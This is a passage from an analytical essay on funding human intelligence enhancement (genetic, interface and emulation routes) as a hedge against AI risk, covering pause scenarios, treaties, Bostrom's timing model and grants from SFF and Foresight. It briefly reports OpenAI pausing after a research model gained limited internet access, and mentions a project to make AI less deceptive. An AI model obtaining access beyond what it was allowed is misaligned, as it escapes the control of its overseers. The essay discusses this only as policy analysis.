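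Donors' fortunes may also rise and fall together. If AI disappointed investors, people with large stakes in technology would have less to give, and AGI would probably be further away. The money could then run short just when slow routes had gained the time they need. This is speculative, but it gives a donor who expects late AGI a reason to put some money aside in investments that don't depend on AI.

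### If greater intelligence isn't enough

Enhanced people might arrive in time and still fail to make AI safe. Alignment might have no practical solution, or it might depend on experiments that nobody can run safely. Enhanced people might also prefer to work on something else, as almost all of today's very clever people do.

Enhancement could also help people avoid building a superintelligence at all. In a discussion with Benson-Tilsen on Manifund, Kaarel Hänni doesn't want anyone to align a superintelligence, and hopes that smarter people would understand why they shouldn't build one and would reorganise society so that nobody did. Benson-Tilsen suspects that very clever people could solve alignment sooner, but thinks it plausible that alignment is so hard that coordinating not to build one would be easier.

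For this cause to defeat the plan completely, enhanced people would have to fail at both alignment and coordination. That is less likely than failing at one, but the two failures are related, because enhanced people who didn't take the danger seriously would fail at both.

Emulation is a partial exception because copies of an existing alignment researcher would add years of working time even if none of them became cleverer. That would help if researchers mainly lack time. Brain technologies in general have an advantage if the difficulty is motivation, because people who already work on alignment could volunteer. Neither advantage helps if no human mind can solve the problem.

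In the simplest case, greater intelligence has a 50% chance of being useless, whichever route supplies it. The chance that the three-route portfolio does any good then falls from 16% to 8%, and the maximum possible chance falls from 20% to 10%. As with early AGI, every route loses the same proportion, so the donor's ranking of them stays the same.

### Whether the routes help one another

The routes also share some tools. Better brain scans would help researchers build emulations and help interface designers place electrodes. Adult gene editing and light-based interfaces both need a safe way to deliver genes to very many neurons. Surgeons might one day implant gene-edited neurons grown from stem cells, which would combine methods from genetics and interface research. Every route would benefit from a test that can detect real improvements in thinking among people who already score near the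 top of existing tests.

Sharing tools in this way adds little to the chance that at least one route succeeds. In the example, suppose that better scanning raises each brain technology's chance of success from 80% to 90% in the cases where brain science is manageable. The chance that at least one of the three routes succeeds rises only from 16% to 16.2%, because in most of those cases at least one would have succeeded anyway. The fact that two routes could use the same tools is a better reason to fund the tools, which could save money on both routes, than to fund every route that might use them.

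Help from enhanced scientists has a similar limitation. Genetically enhanced adults who started work in the 2050s could speed up an unfinished emulation project, and emulated biologists could study the genetics of intelligence. But one route must succeed before the scientists it produces can help with another. Their help makes a second success more likely but not a first, so it matters only if the second route can do something the first can't.

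Partial successes are more useful because they could come while all the main projects are still running. A link between two brains or a modest gain from adult gene editing might make researchers slightly better at their jobs. A donor who wants progress on one route to help the others should therefore look for early gains in adults, though nobody has yet shown that either method makes scientists more productive.

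The routes can also affect one another by changing when AGI arrives. Rahul Swaminathan, a donor to Benson-Tilsen's project, suggested on Manifund that plausible alternatives to AGI could make a pause easier to accept. If so, visible progress on one route would give the others more time. Emulation research might instead bring AGI sooner by contributing to AI research. In the example, if adding emulation to genetics and interfaces raised the chance of early AGI from 80% to 82%, the chance of a success would fall from 15% to 14.4%.

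Small changes in the probability of early AGI matter so much because that probability limits the portfolio's chance of success. If the chance of early AGI were 80%, and all three routes were certain to work whenever AGI came late, the portfolio would have a 20% chance of success. Cutting the chance of early AGI to 70% would raise the portfolio's chance to 30% without improving any of the technologies.

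## What a pause in AI development would change

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide, but Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they seem to favour building it after a very long delay. They have also suggested that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help the world through the transition. According to TsviBT, Yudkowsky mainly hopes that enhanced people would solve alignment during the delay. This plan is pause-conditional, meaning that it helps only, or mainly, if a pause gives it time to finish.

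When donating to Benson-Tilsen's project on Manifund, Rafe Kennedy gave a reason to fund such a plan before any pause exists. Kennedy thinks the best hope is to stop developing AI for a long while, and is glad that many people are working on that. But a pause would leave alignment unsolved, and Kennedy expects that the world would still urgently need a lasting solution. Kennedy wants somebody to have started on what a friend calls "winning the peace".

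That is a good argument for starting work that takes decades, although ordinary alignment researchers would also benefit from the extra years. Benson-Tilsen's case depends less on a pause than Yudkowsky's does. He thinks there is a substantial chance that AGI proves so hard to build that enhanced people arrive in time without anyone slowing AI down.

### What a grant is worth if a pause comes

The value that a pause adds to a grant is roughly

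*P*(*L*) × Δ*q*(*L*) × *B*

where *P*(*L*) is the chance of a pause lasting at least *L* years, Δ*q*(*L*) is the extra chance that the route finishes in time because of the grant, and *B* is the cut in risk if it does.

Suppose that AGI would arrive in 2030 without a pause, and that each year of a pause delays it by a year. Suppose also that a serious pause has a 20% chance of happening and a 5% chance of collapsing each year once it starts. The chance of a pause that lasts ten years is then 0.2 × 0.95¹⁰, or 12%. The table uses the earlier lead times and assumes that work on each route starts in 2027. Its grants and benefits are invented, as are the 20% and 5% figures.

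| Length of pause | AGI arrives | Route funded, and when it would finish | Chance of the pause | Extra chance of finishing | Risk cut if it finishes | Value of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2032 | Any | 18% | None | – | 0 |
| 10 years | 2040 | Link between two people (2035–2041) | 12% | 10% | 4 points | 0.05 points |
| 30 years | 2060 | Genetics (2053–2058) | 4.3% | 10% | 40 points | 0.17 points |
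| 30 years | 2060 | Large interface (2043–2074) or emulation (2048–2075) | 4.3% | 5% | 40 points | 0.09 points |

If AGI were otherwise due in 2030, a two-year pause would not give any of the routes enough time to be ready first. A ten-year pause could give enough time only for the link between two people, which might not help much with alignment. A thirty-year pause could be enough for any of the routes, but the large interface and emulation might easily take longer. If AGI were instead due in 2052, a two-year pause could make a difference, because the first genetically enhanced adults might be ready in 2053.

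The figure for genetics is on the high side, because the enhanced adults would have only two to seven years to work before AGI arrived. In the ten-stage model of alignment research from *The benefit of intervening sooner*, their chance of finishing within seven years is about 0.3%. With a 50-year pause, people ready in 2055 would have 25 years to work and about an 80% chance of finishing. But under the assumptions above, a pause has only a 1.5% chance of lasting that long, and the grant would be worth about 0.05 points.

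A 30-year pause would be long enough to produce genetically enhanced people, but they would probably need more time to solve alignment. They would first have to persuade governments to extend the pause, so a treaty with no end date suits the genetic plan much better than one with a fixed term.

### The slowdowns of 2026

Two leading AI companies slowed down voluntarily in 2026. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company explained the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

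Anthropic's delay was longer but narrower. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve AI more slowly. The company then postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said in the announcement that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

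In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland reported the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research would continue.

Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland expects the longer wait to delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would lose little because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from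 the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is only weak evidence for either.

A pause by a single country wouldn't gain much time either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty in 2025. The accompanying paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years.

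| Slowdown | Estimated delay to advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | 4–5 weeks |
| 60-day to 90-day waiting period | 3.5–5 months |
| The United States pauses alone | About 6 months |
| The United States and China pause, without enforcement elsewhere | A couple of years |
| The AI Futures Project's proposed deal | 10 years |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Potentially decades |

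None of the steps companies have taken comes close to saving any of the routes. The shortest proposed delay that might save one is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

### What a long pause would require

MIRI's treaty is the only one of these proposals designed to last long enough for genetic enhancement. The treaty, proposed by Scher and colleagues, would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than several leading models from 2025 used. Owners of computing clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move them into monitored facilities. If a country kept trying to build superintelligence, others could impose sanctions and,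 as a last resort, attack its facilities.

The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods reduce the computing power that training needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 over ten years, so ordinary computers might eventually be enough to train dangerous AI. A 30-year pause would therefore depend much more on stopping research than on counting chips, and small research groups are hard to detect.

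The treaty has no end date. Governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a several-year record of success, experts agreed that their methods worked, and the world had strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. A country could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to give up its large computing clusters.

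Shorter agreements may be easier to sign. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a fixed term of five years, extendable by two, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. Finke warns that companies expecting the agreement to lapse could use the time to prepare to race ahead. Even with the extension, only the link between two people could be ready in time, and that would take some luck.

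Some arms treaties have lasted as long as a childhood. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and the treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, which was meant to be permanent, lasted from 1987 until the United States withdrew in 2019. But North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and a single such failure under an AI treaty could be fatal.

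Support for some kind of slowdown has grown. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. It does not ask for an immediate halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

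Governments are further from supporting a pause than the companies' employees are. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). Those measures could help with a later treaty, but they wouldn't stop anyone from training a model. President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). If the American government kept that position, China's cooperation would not be enough to bring about a pause.

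Forecasts are only a rough guide to *P*(*L*). In Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024), forecasters gave a 2.5% chance that one of those companies would pause all its largest training runs for safety before 2026. None did, but OpenAI did something similar nine months after the deadline. Traders on a play-money prediction market put the chance of an enforced international moratorium before 2034 at 23%. That is close to the 20% in the example, but it seems high given the American position. A one-year moratorium would also count.

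### Fund now or wait for a pause

A donor could keep the money until governments agree to a pause and then fund enhancement. If no pause came, the donor could spend it on something else.

Suppose the chance of a pause is *p*, and that a grant made now would do an amount of good *v* if the pause came and none otherwise. Waiting would lose a fraction *d* of that good. If no pause came, the saved money would do an amount of good *w* elsewhere. Giving now is better if

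*p* × *v* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *w*

With a 20% chance of a pause, *v* × *d* must be more than four times *w*.

The answer depends mostly on *d*, the share of the value lost by waiting. If a pause begins in 2030 and has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, a donor who waits three years loses about 14% of the value, because the pause has to last three years longer. The early grant would then have to do 28 times as much good during a pause as the money would do elsewhere without one. But if the pause had to end in 2055, waiting three years would lose all of the value, because enhanced adults would be ready in 2056 instead of 2053. The early grant would then have to do only four times as much good.

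Waiting also has a downside if AGI would arrive slowly even without a pause. In the model from *The benefit of intervening sooner*, if the yearly chance of catastrophe is 5%, having the enhancement method in 5 years instead of 15 cuts the risk by 4.2 percentage points. A donor who spent a decade waiting for governments to act could lose that benefit, though the expected loss is smaller because the plan might fail anyway.

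Early grants also have an advantage because very few people fund strong amplification today. Once a pause began, governments and large foundations might see the need for human thinkers and pay for much of the work, in which case a donor's grant would add little.

Money can't remove the wait when research steps have to happen one after another. If biologists need three years to learn whether edited animals stay healthy, a large budget in 2030 can't produce the result in 2031. A project that had already finished those studies could use the same budget to begin the next step. This favours paying now for slow, fairly cheap research, and saving the money for expensive facilities until a long pause looks likely.

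The donor might also get some warning of a pause. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes how the United States and China might begin by sharing information about AI systems, then test ways of checking each other's computing, and only later agree to limits. Amodei mentions a small step already taken in that direction, an American agreement with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The donor could release more money when formal talks about training limits begin. But MIRI also thinks a crisis could make governments act suddenly, leaving the donor little time to prepare.

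### How a treaty would affect emulation

Limits on computing power could obstruct emulation even if nobody meant them to. Scher and colleagues define AI as "a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning", among other things. Read literally, this definition includes an emulated person. They chose a broad definition so that companies couldn't escape the treaty by inventing a new kind of AI.

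One human emulation would need an estimated 10,000 to 40,000 high-end chips. If those chips are about as powerful as H100s, that is 625 to 2,500 times the limit for an unmonitored cluster. Every human emulation would therefore have to run in a monitored facility. Inspectors would also need some way to tell an emulated person from a banned AI system, which could be hard if both ran on the same hardware.

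The limit on training could be a worse problem. The draft defines a training run as any computation that improves an AI's parameters by a learning method, so an emulated brain that learned by changing its synapses might count as one. If regulators counted all its computation as training, an emulation running on 10,000 H100s at full speed would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. An emulation that couldn't learn might avoid this rule, but it would be much less useful.

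The ban on research into faster and more efficient chips would also keep emulation too expensive for more than a few exceptional researchers.

Mapping brains would probably remain legal at first, because the draft allows AI for specific scientific purposes. However, Scher and colleagues say regulators might restrict brain mapping and brain-inspired AI if these fields seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Some donors avoid emulation because they fear the same spillover. That fear is reasonable during a pause, because a new method that needed little computing power could undermine the whole agreement.

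Negotiators could exempt brain emulation from a pause, but they would have to decide how fast an emulation could run and how many copies an operator could make. A thousand fast copies of a brilliant person might alarm other countries almost as much as an AI would. Genetic enhancement and brain interfaces would face much less difficulty, since neither needs a new general-purpose AI.

A pause would still deprive all three routes of help from better AI. This would affect genetic enhancement least, because most of its lead time is spent waiting for children to grow up.

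### Whether a human alternative would help to win a pause

Swaminathan suggests that alternatives to AGI would make a pause easier to accept, which is plausible because people want AGI partly for what it might invent. Benson-Tilsen told donors on Manifund that a secondary benefit of his project is that it offers a vision of progress through intelligence that doesn't require AGI.

Governments would have to agree to a pause within a few years, but by then genetic enhancement could offer only laboratory results and a promise of gifted adults in the 2050s. That would offer little to a sick person who hopes AI will find a cure. Visible medical progress might do more to win support for a pause, and it could come from narrow AI, which MIRI's proposed treaty would allow.

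Genetic enhancement could also make a pause less popular. Benson-Tilsen himself guesses that most of the public opposes genetic selection for intelligence. A campaign that presented designer babies as the purpose of a pause might lose people who support a pause because they fear losing their jobs. Donors who want both a pause and enhancement would do better to keep the campaigns separate, without hiding their motives.

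A human alternative is more likely to help sustain an existing pause. After 20 years, people would be impatient for the benefits of AI and might doubt that alignment researchers were making progress. A healthy group of very able young adults would be evidence that waiting had achieved something. If some of them advanced alignment research, governments would also have a better reason to extend the treaty than the fears that led them to sign it.

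### Bostrom's case against long delays

Bostrom thinks supporters of long pauses neglect the deaths that a superintelligence might prevent. About 170,000 people die every day, which adds up to about 1.9 billion over a 30-year pause, and a superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation and may be wise to wait for a better surgeon, but could die while waiting.

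His simplest calculation asks only how long people alive today can expect to live. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with a safe one. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy if the risk *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or *x* < 97%. But this compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. The table gives the best delay for several cases from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

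| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| 99% | 36 years | 16 years | 4.9 years |

The percentages are relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 50% to 45%. People should wait as long as the fall in AI risk is worth more to them than the chance of dying in the meantime. If *m*₀ is the yearly chance of death now (1/40), *m*₁ is the chance after a successful launch (1/1,400) and *k* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

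(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *k*)

That is about 19% if the risk falls by 10% a year, but 69% if it falls by only 1%. When safety research is slow, people in the model do better to accept a very high risk, because they will probably die before it falls much.

Bostrom's model assumes a constant rate of safety progress, but enhancement is meant to raise that rate, which would strengthen the case for the human-first plan. Suppose the risk starts at 80% and ordinary researchers reduce it by 1% a year. Without enhancement, the best plan is to launch AI after 14 years, which gives people an average of about 313 more years of life. If enhanced people start work after 25 years and the risk then falls by 10% a year, the best plan is to launch after 36 years, and the average rises to about 482 years.

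If enhancement failed, people could still launch after 25 years and would expect about 302 years, only slightly fewer than the 313 from launching immediately. So even a 6% chance that enhancement works would justify waiting to find out. But the result depends heavily on the initial risk. If that risk is 50%, launching immediately gives 700 years, while waiting for enhanced people gives 534 even if they are certain to succeed. On these numbers, the plan makes sense only for people about as pessimistic as its supporters.

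The model also excludes future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. Bostrom considers only people alive today and leaves other perspectives for later work. He cites his 2003 paper, which showed that very long delays could in theory be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely. A donor who cares about future people therefore has much more reason to support a long pause than the table suggests. Even for existing people, valuing earlier years of life more than later ones can lengthen the best delay. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, a 3% yearly discount raises the best delay from 14 to 76 years.

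Under many combinations of assumptions, Bostrom would rather move quickly to AGI and pause briefly just before full deployment, when researchers could study the actual system they had to make safe. Scher and colleagues had already argued against waiting, because nobody can reliably predict when an AI will become dangerous. Once a company has trained a dangerous system, governments must control everyone who can run it, which is harder than preventing the training.

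A late, brief pause would not help the slow routes either. A two-year pause beginning in 2030 would end before the oldest children from a genetic programme started in 2027 were born.

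## What donors have actually funded

Only a few donors have publicly funded human enhancement out of fear of AI, and the sums are small. The clearest case is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which set aside $2 million to $4 million for enhancement in 2026. Companies have raised far more for brain interfaces, mostly by promising to treat patients and make a profit.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's enhancement round

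The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million of Jaan Tallinn's money in 2026, with a tenth of it set aside for a round on enhancement. Climate change and animal welfare each have a round of the same size. The organisers chose these three themes partly because earlier rounds may not have supported such work. Tallinn has the final say on grants.

One of the organisers' stated reasons is that AI could replace humanity entirely if people aren't careful. They cite a public statement in which the heads of leading AI companies ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They also point out that human intelligence produced antibiotics, vaccines and clean water. The money can pay for philosophical work on how people should use enhancement, so some of it may not go to any of the three routes.

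The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November and to pay the grants by the end of March 2027. No list of winners was easy to find in early December. The total could well exceed $4 million. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the fund's 2025 results show that each of the six most recent rounds gave more than the top of its estimated range. The closest precedent, a 2024 round solely for safeguards built into AI hardware, gave $4.1 million against an estimate of $1 million to $4 million.

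SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". SFF invites several people, called Recommenders, to judge the applications. For each applicant, a Recommender draws a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do, and adjusts it after discussion with the others. Tallinn draws similar curves for the Recommenders, showing how much he wants to rely on each one. Software turns the curves into a list of grants, which Tallinn can change.

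The curves are estimates of marginal return, but the process also divides the money among Recommenders, which can produce a split that none of them wanted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three Recommenders direct $1 million each. Two rate the next dollar at 9 out of 10 for genetics and 4 for interfaces, while the third rates it at 3 for genetics and 9 for interfaces. If these ratings don't fall as the money is spent, genetics gets $2 million and interfaces get $1 million. Averaging the ratings would give genetics 7 and interfaces 5.7, so genetics would get the whole $3 million.

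SFF uses an average for part of the money. In 2025 it added a simulated Recommender with the mean opinion of the real ones, whose recommendations made up about a tenth of the total. But SFF designed the process to favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited about over projects that all of them find acceptable.

Benson-Tilsen, a Recommender for the enhancement round, has said publicly that he favours genetics. He would have to change his mind about the safety of emulation before supporting a project on it. He doesn't know how to speed up work on interfaces, so he would consider funding studies of where interface research lacks money or how extra connections could make someone much more intelligent.

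He mainly wants projects that could lead to strong amplification. His ideal applicant would describe a technology, plan the whole path to it, identify the main obstacles and propose work on one of them. He admits this standard is unrealistic and would accept a project that met part of it.

When a commenter asked whether Benson-Tilsen was relying on a pause or on AGI being far away, he answered that both mattered, and that he rejects confident predictions of early AGI with or without a pause. He would like something faster than genetics but doesn't see anything likely to work. His views will influence the round but won't decide it, because he is one of several Recommenders and Tallinn can overrule them all.

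### A grant to a genetics company in 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had already funded one company close to the genetic route. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a startup trying to make human eggs from stem cells. That was more than the $548,000 SFF recommended for METR in the same round, but less than half the $1.6 million for MIRI.

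At least two Recommenders publicly disowned the Ovelle grant, and no other grant on the published list drew more than one such objection. SFF doesn't say why they objected, or whether the grant's supporters were thinking of AI, infertility or something else. Nate Soares, who has argued for enhancing human minds, was one of the six Recommenders in the group that supplied most of the money, but SFF doesn't say who backed Ovelle.

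This grant is in one way better evidence of a preference for genetics than the 2026 budget. Ovelle competed for the same money as AI safety organisations, and at least one judge must have thought it deserved a substantial share. In 2026, enhancement projects compete only with one another, for a sum whose approximate size SFF set in advance. A donor can learn from the results which enhancement projects the judges liked best, but not whether the judges would have preferred those projects to alignment research.

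The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also estimated where further money would do the most good. For *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), its staff simulated budgets $5 million and $15 million larger. Ovelle isn't on the resulting list, though the simulation may have given it a little more, because SFF left out any sum that was both under $100,000 and under a tenth of the applicant's request. The judges apparently thought that one large grant to Ovelle was worthwhile but that most of the next $15 million would be better spent elsewhere.

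That is a judgement about one company, and SFF's list doesn't show what the same people would have thought of a laboratory working on the epigenetic problem.

### The Foresight Institute's grants

The Foresight Institute has funded brain technologies because of AI for longer than SFF has. According to its *Fund the science and technology of the future*, its AI safety programme has awarded $2 million to $5 million a year since August 2023. That total covers every subject in the programme, including computer security and cooperation between AI systems. Staff screen the applications and send the strong ones to technical advisers.

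In an early version of the programme, Foresight planned to give $1 million to $1.2 million a year across three areas, one of them brain technology. It hoped that faster progress on emulation would lead to software minds with human values before unaligned AGI arrived. It also offered to pay for research into why the area might be a bad choice.

By 2025 the Foresight Institute's planned budget had grown to between $4.5 million and $5.5 million a year, across four areas. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) describes the programme as a response to shortening AGI timelines. One area, "Neurotech to Integrate with or Compete Against AGI", covered interfaces, emulation and "lo-fi" emulation, which means training a model on recordings of behaviour and brain activity without copying the brain in detail. An equal split would have given this area $1.1 million to $1.4 million a year.

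The Foresight Institute has described eight past projects in this area, without the amounts:

- a project to measure how every neuron in a roundworm responds to its inputs
- silicon nanoparticles that would reduce the scattering of light in living brain tissue
- a test of whether a model trained on an animal's behaviour can pass for the animal
- a report on emulating brains at human scale
- a simulation that would grow a brain from a single cell
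- an X-ray method for mapping human brains much faster
- a study of whether brain interfaces could help people oversee AI within five years
- an attempt to make AI less deceptive by having it represent itself and others similarly

Five of the eight Foresight projects listed as examples are about emulation or brain mapping. Only one is mainly about interfaces, and its money would pay for a review and a plan, not a device. The nanoparticle project could help both emulation and interfaces by letting microscopes see deeper into a living brain. The remaining project doesn't enhance anyone. Emulation seems to get more attention than interfaces, though these examples don't show how Foresight divided its money.

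The roundworm project, led by Ed Boyden and Konrad Kording, is the most relevant to the main obstacle because measuring how each neuron responds could show what a wiring map leaves out. Some people worry that this kind of knowledge could spill over into AI development, but an AI company could probably learn little from such a small nervous system.

The Foresight Institute changed its plans twice in 2026. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered about $3 million a year across seven areas, along with computing power and office space in San Francisco and Berlin. Interfaces and emulation shared one area, which would receive about $430,000 if the money were split equally, roughly a third of the 2025 figure. Foresight still justified the area by saying it could improve humanity's "defensive position" as AI advances.

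The Foresight Institute made emulation a separate subject in a later call, which closed on October 31. The science part of the call, *AI-first science*, presents emulation as an alternative to misaligned AI but doesn't list interfaces as a subject. Genetics appears for the first time, as a small part of a section mostly about ageing. That section invites work that improves people beyond the present human baseline, and asks for datasets that could be used to test genetic predictors and gene editing independently. Independent tests of the genetic scores that companies sell would help genetic enhancement, but the section doesn't mention intelligence.

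Foresight considers AI timelines more explicitly than SFF does. It asks whether a project is feasible if AGI comes soon, and favours results within one to three years. SFF's organisers ask what "the next century" of self-enhancement could look like. Foresight's rule is sensible for choosing experiments, but a useful human emulation is probably decades away, so a project can meet every three-year milestone and still contribute to something that arrives after AGI. The rule also favours lo-fi emulation, which is quicker to build but gives less reason to trust the result.

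Grants in the October call typically range from $30,000 to $100,000. At $100 per neuron, $100,000 would map about 1,000 of the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. Grants of this size are better spent on a new method or a first experiment, which a larger funder could then take up.

Foresight's October call requires grantees to make their code, data and results open, and SFF requires the same by default, with exceptions where openness might do harm. This is a good rule for most science because other researchers can build on the results, but in emulation it also makes spillover easier. A donor who fears spillover might prefer to negotiate different terms directly with a laboratory.

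### The Berkeley Genomics Project

Benson-Tilsen founded the Berkeley Genomics Project with Rachel Reid to speed up strong genetic enhancement. It holds conferences, publishes technical and ethical articles, and tries to connect scientists with investors, but it doesn't run a laboratory. When Benson-Tilsen first asked for donations on Manifund, he wrote that even the minimum funding would pay for his flat for another month.

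Rafe Kennedy gave $7,000. Kennedy expects AGI sooner than Benson-Tilsen does, but saw three ways there might still be enough time for the plan to work: Benson-Tilsen could be right, AI progress could stall, or people could arrange a slowdown. *The benefit of intervening sooner* helped Kennedy think about slow plans. Kennedy mostly relied on Benson-Tilsen's judgement of the biology. Kennedy considered giving more but wanted to keep some money for other ways of reducing the risk.

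Other small donors gave various reasons. Dusan Nesic called genetic enhancement the main way to a good future if AGI is slow to arrive or people stop it, and said he wanted his children to be as clever as possible. Mati Roy described a gift as symbolic. Rahul Swaminathan thought it would be sad if such an obvious idea didn't reach its minimum funding.

Gifts of this size can matter a great deal to a project with one or two people. If the founder needs a few thousand dollars to keep working, the first dollars do much more good than later ones. But such a project can easily pass that point, after which another $7,000 pays for only part of a conference or a report.

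More than 100 scientists, entrepreneurs and parents attended the project's first summit in June 2025, and it organised another for June 2026. It has also begun a series of reports on chromosome selection. A later appeal, *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project*, again gives AI risk as a reason to donate. It offers a conversation to anyone considering more than $1,000, and suggests that people with more than $20,000 might also consider funding or investing in science. That is sensible advice, because solving the epigenetic problem will require experiments, and those need funding.

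### Companies, governments and other foundations

Brain interfaces attract the most commercial money. Neuralink raised $650 million in one round in June 2025. Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, raised about $250 million in January 2026 and hopes to communicate with neurons through molecules and ultrasound instead of implanted electrodes. The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £69 million (about $90 million) programme for more precise interfaces aimed at brain disorders.

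ARIA's motive is medical, but the companies have mixed motives. Elon Musk has long said that Neuralink should help people keep up with AI, and Altman has written favourably about merging with machines. Their investors presumably also expect a profit. For a donor, the founders' aims matter less than how much of the money pays for safer and denser connections.

Commercial genetics is smaller. Preventive's backers have put in almost $30 million to prevent disease, and parents pay for embryo screening to benefit their own children, so neither group needs an interest in AI risk to spend this money.

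Funding brain research can even work against the human-first plan, as Flourish's search for the brain's core algorithm might. The Astera Institute, funded by the software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, is harder to classify. Its *Residency* page lists a "Neuro-AI" programme with separate branches for neuroscience, AI and AI safety. Such a programme could make AI safer, more capable or both, but neither is the same as making people more intelligent.

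Donors who like unusual science don't necessarily choose enhancement. In *ACX Grants Results 2025*, Scott Alexander (2025) announced 42 grants from 654 applications. Most went to subjects such as kidney donation, disease control, forecasting and AI policy. A few projects remain secret, and he says he turned down many good ideas because of conflicts of interest, lack of money or too little time to evaluate them. A route's absence from such a list is therefore poor evidence that the donor considered and rejected it.

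### What the totals imply for the next dollar

The table brings the main sums together. Foresight doesn't publish a budget for each area, so its figures assume equal shares.

| Source of the money | Route | Amount | Main stated reason | Whether AI timelines entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFF, 2025 (Ovelle Bio) | Genetics | $667,000 | None given | Not stated |
| SFF, 2026 enhancement round | Open to all three | $2–4 million planned | AI, health and human progress | Yes, for one Recommender |
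| Foresight, 2025 | Emulation and interfaces | About $1.1–1.4 million | AI | Yes, prefers results in 1–3 years |
| Foresight, early 2026 | Emulation and interfaces | About $430,000 | AI | Yes, prefers results in 1–3 years |
| Kennedy's gift to the Berkeley Genomics Project | Genetics | $7,000 | AI | Yes, hopes for a pause or slow progress |
| Preventive's investors | Genetics | Almost $30 million | Preventing disease | No sign of it |
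| Neuralink and Merge Labs, one round each | Interfaces | About $900 million | Medicine, profit and keeping up with AI | Unclear |
| ARIA | Interfaces | About $90 million | Medicine | No sign of it |

The first five rows total $4.2 million to $6.5 million over two years, even if Ovelle's grant counts as a response to AI. The three sources of interface money at the bottom of the table total about $990 million, at least 150 times as much. The 2026 portion of the donors' money equals 0.13% to 0.24% of that year's AI safety spending, which is $1.85 billion based on Manifund's estimates.

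These totals leave out private gifts and any relevant grants from the Amaranth Foundation, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, the Long-Term Future Fund or Coefficient Giving. A single unknown donor with $5 million could double the philanthropic total, so the exact figure matters less than the large gap between it and the commercial money.

Because of the gap, a donor interested in interfaces shouldn't pay for general progress on electrodes. A $3 million gift would add about 0.3% to the $990 million, but it might cover the whole cost of testing extra wiring in animals, which the companies have little reason to do.

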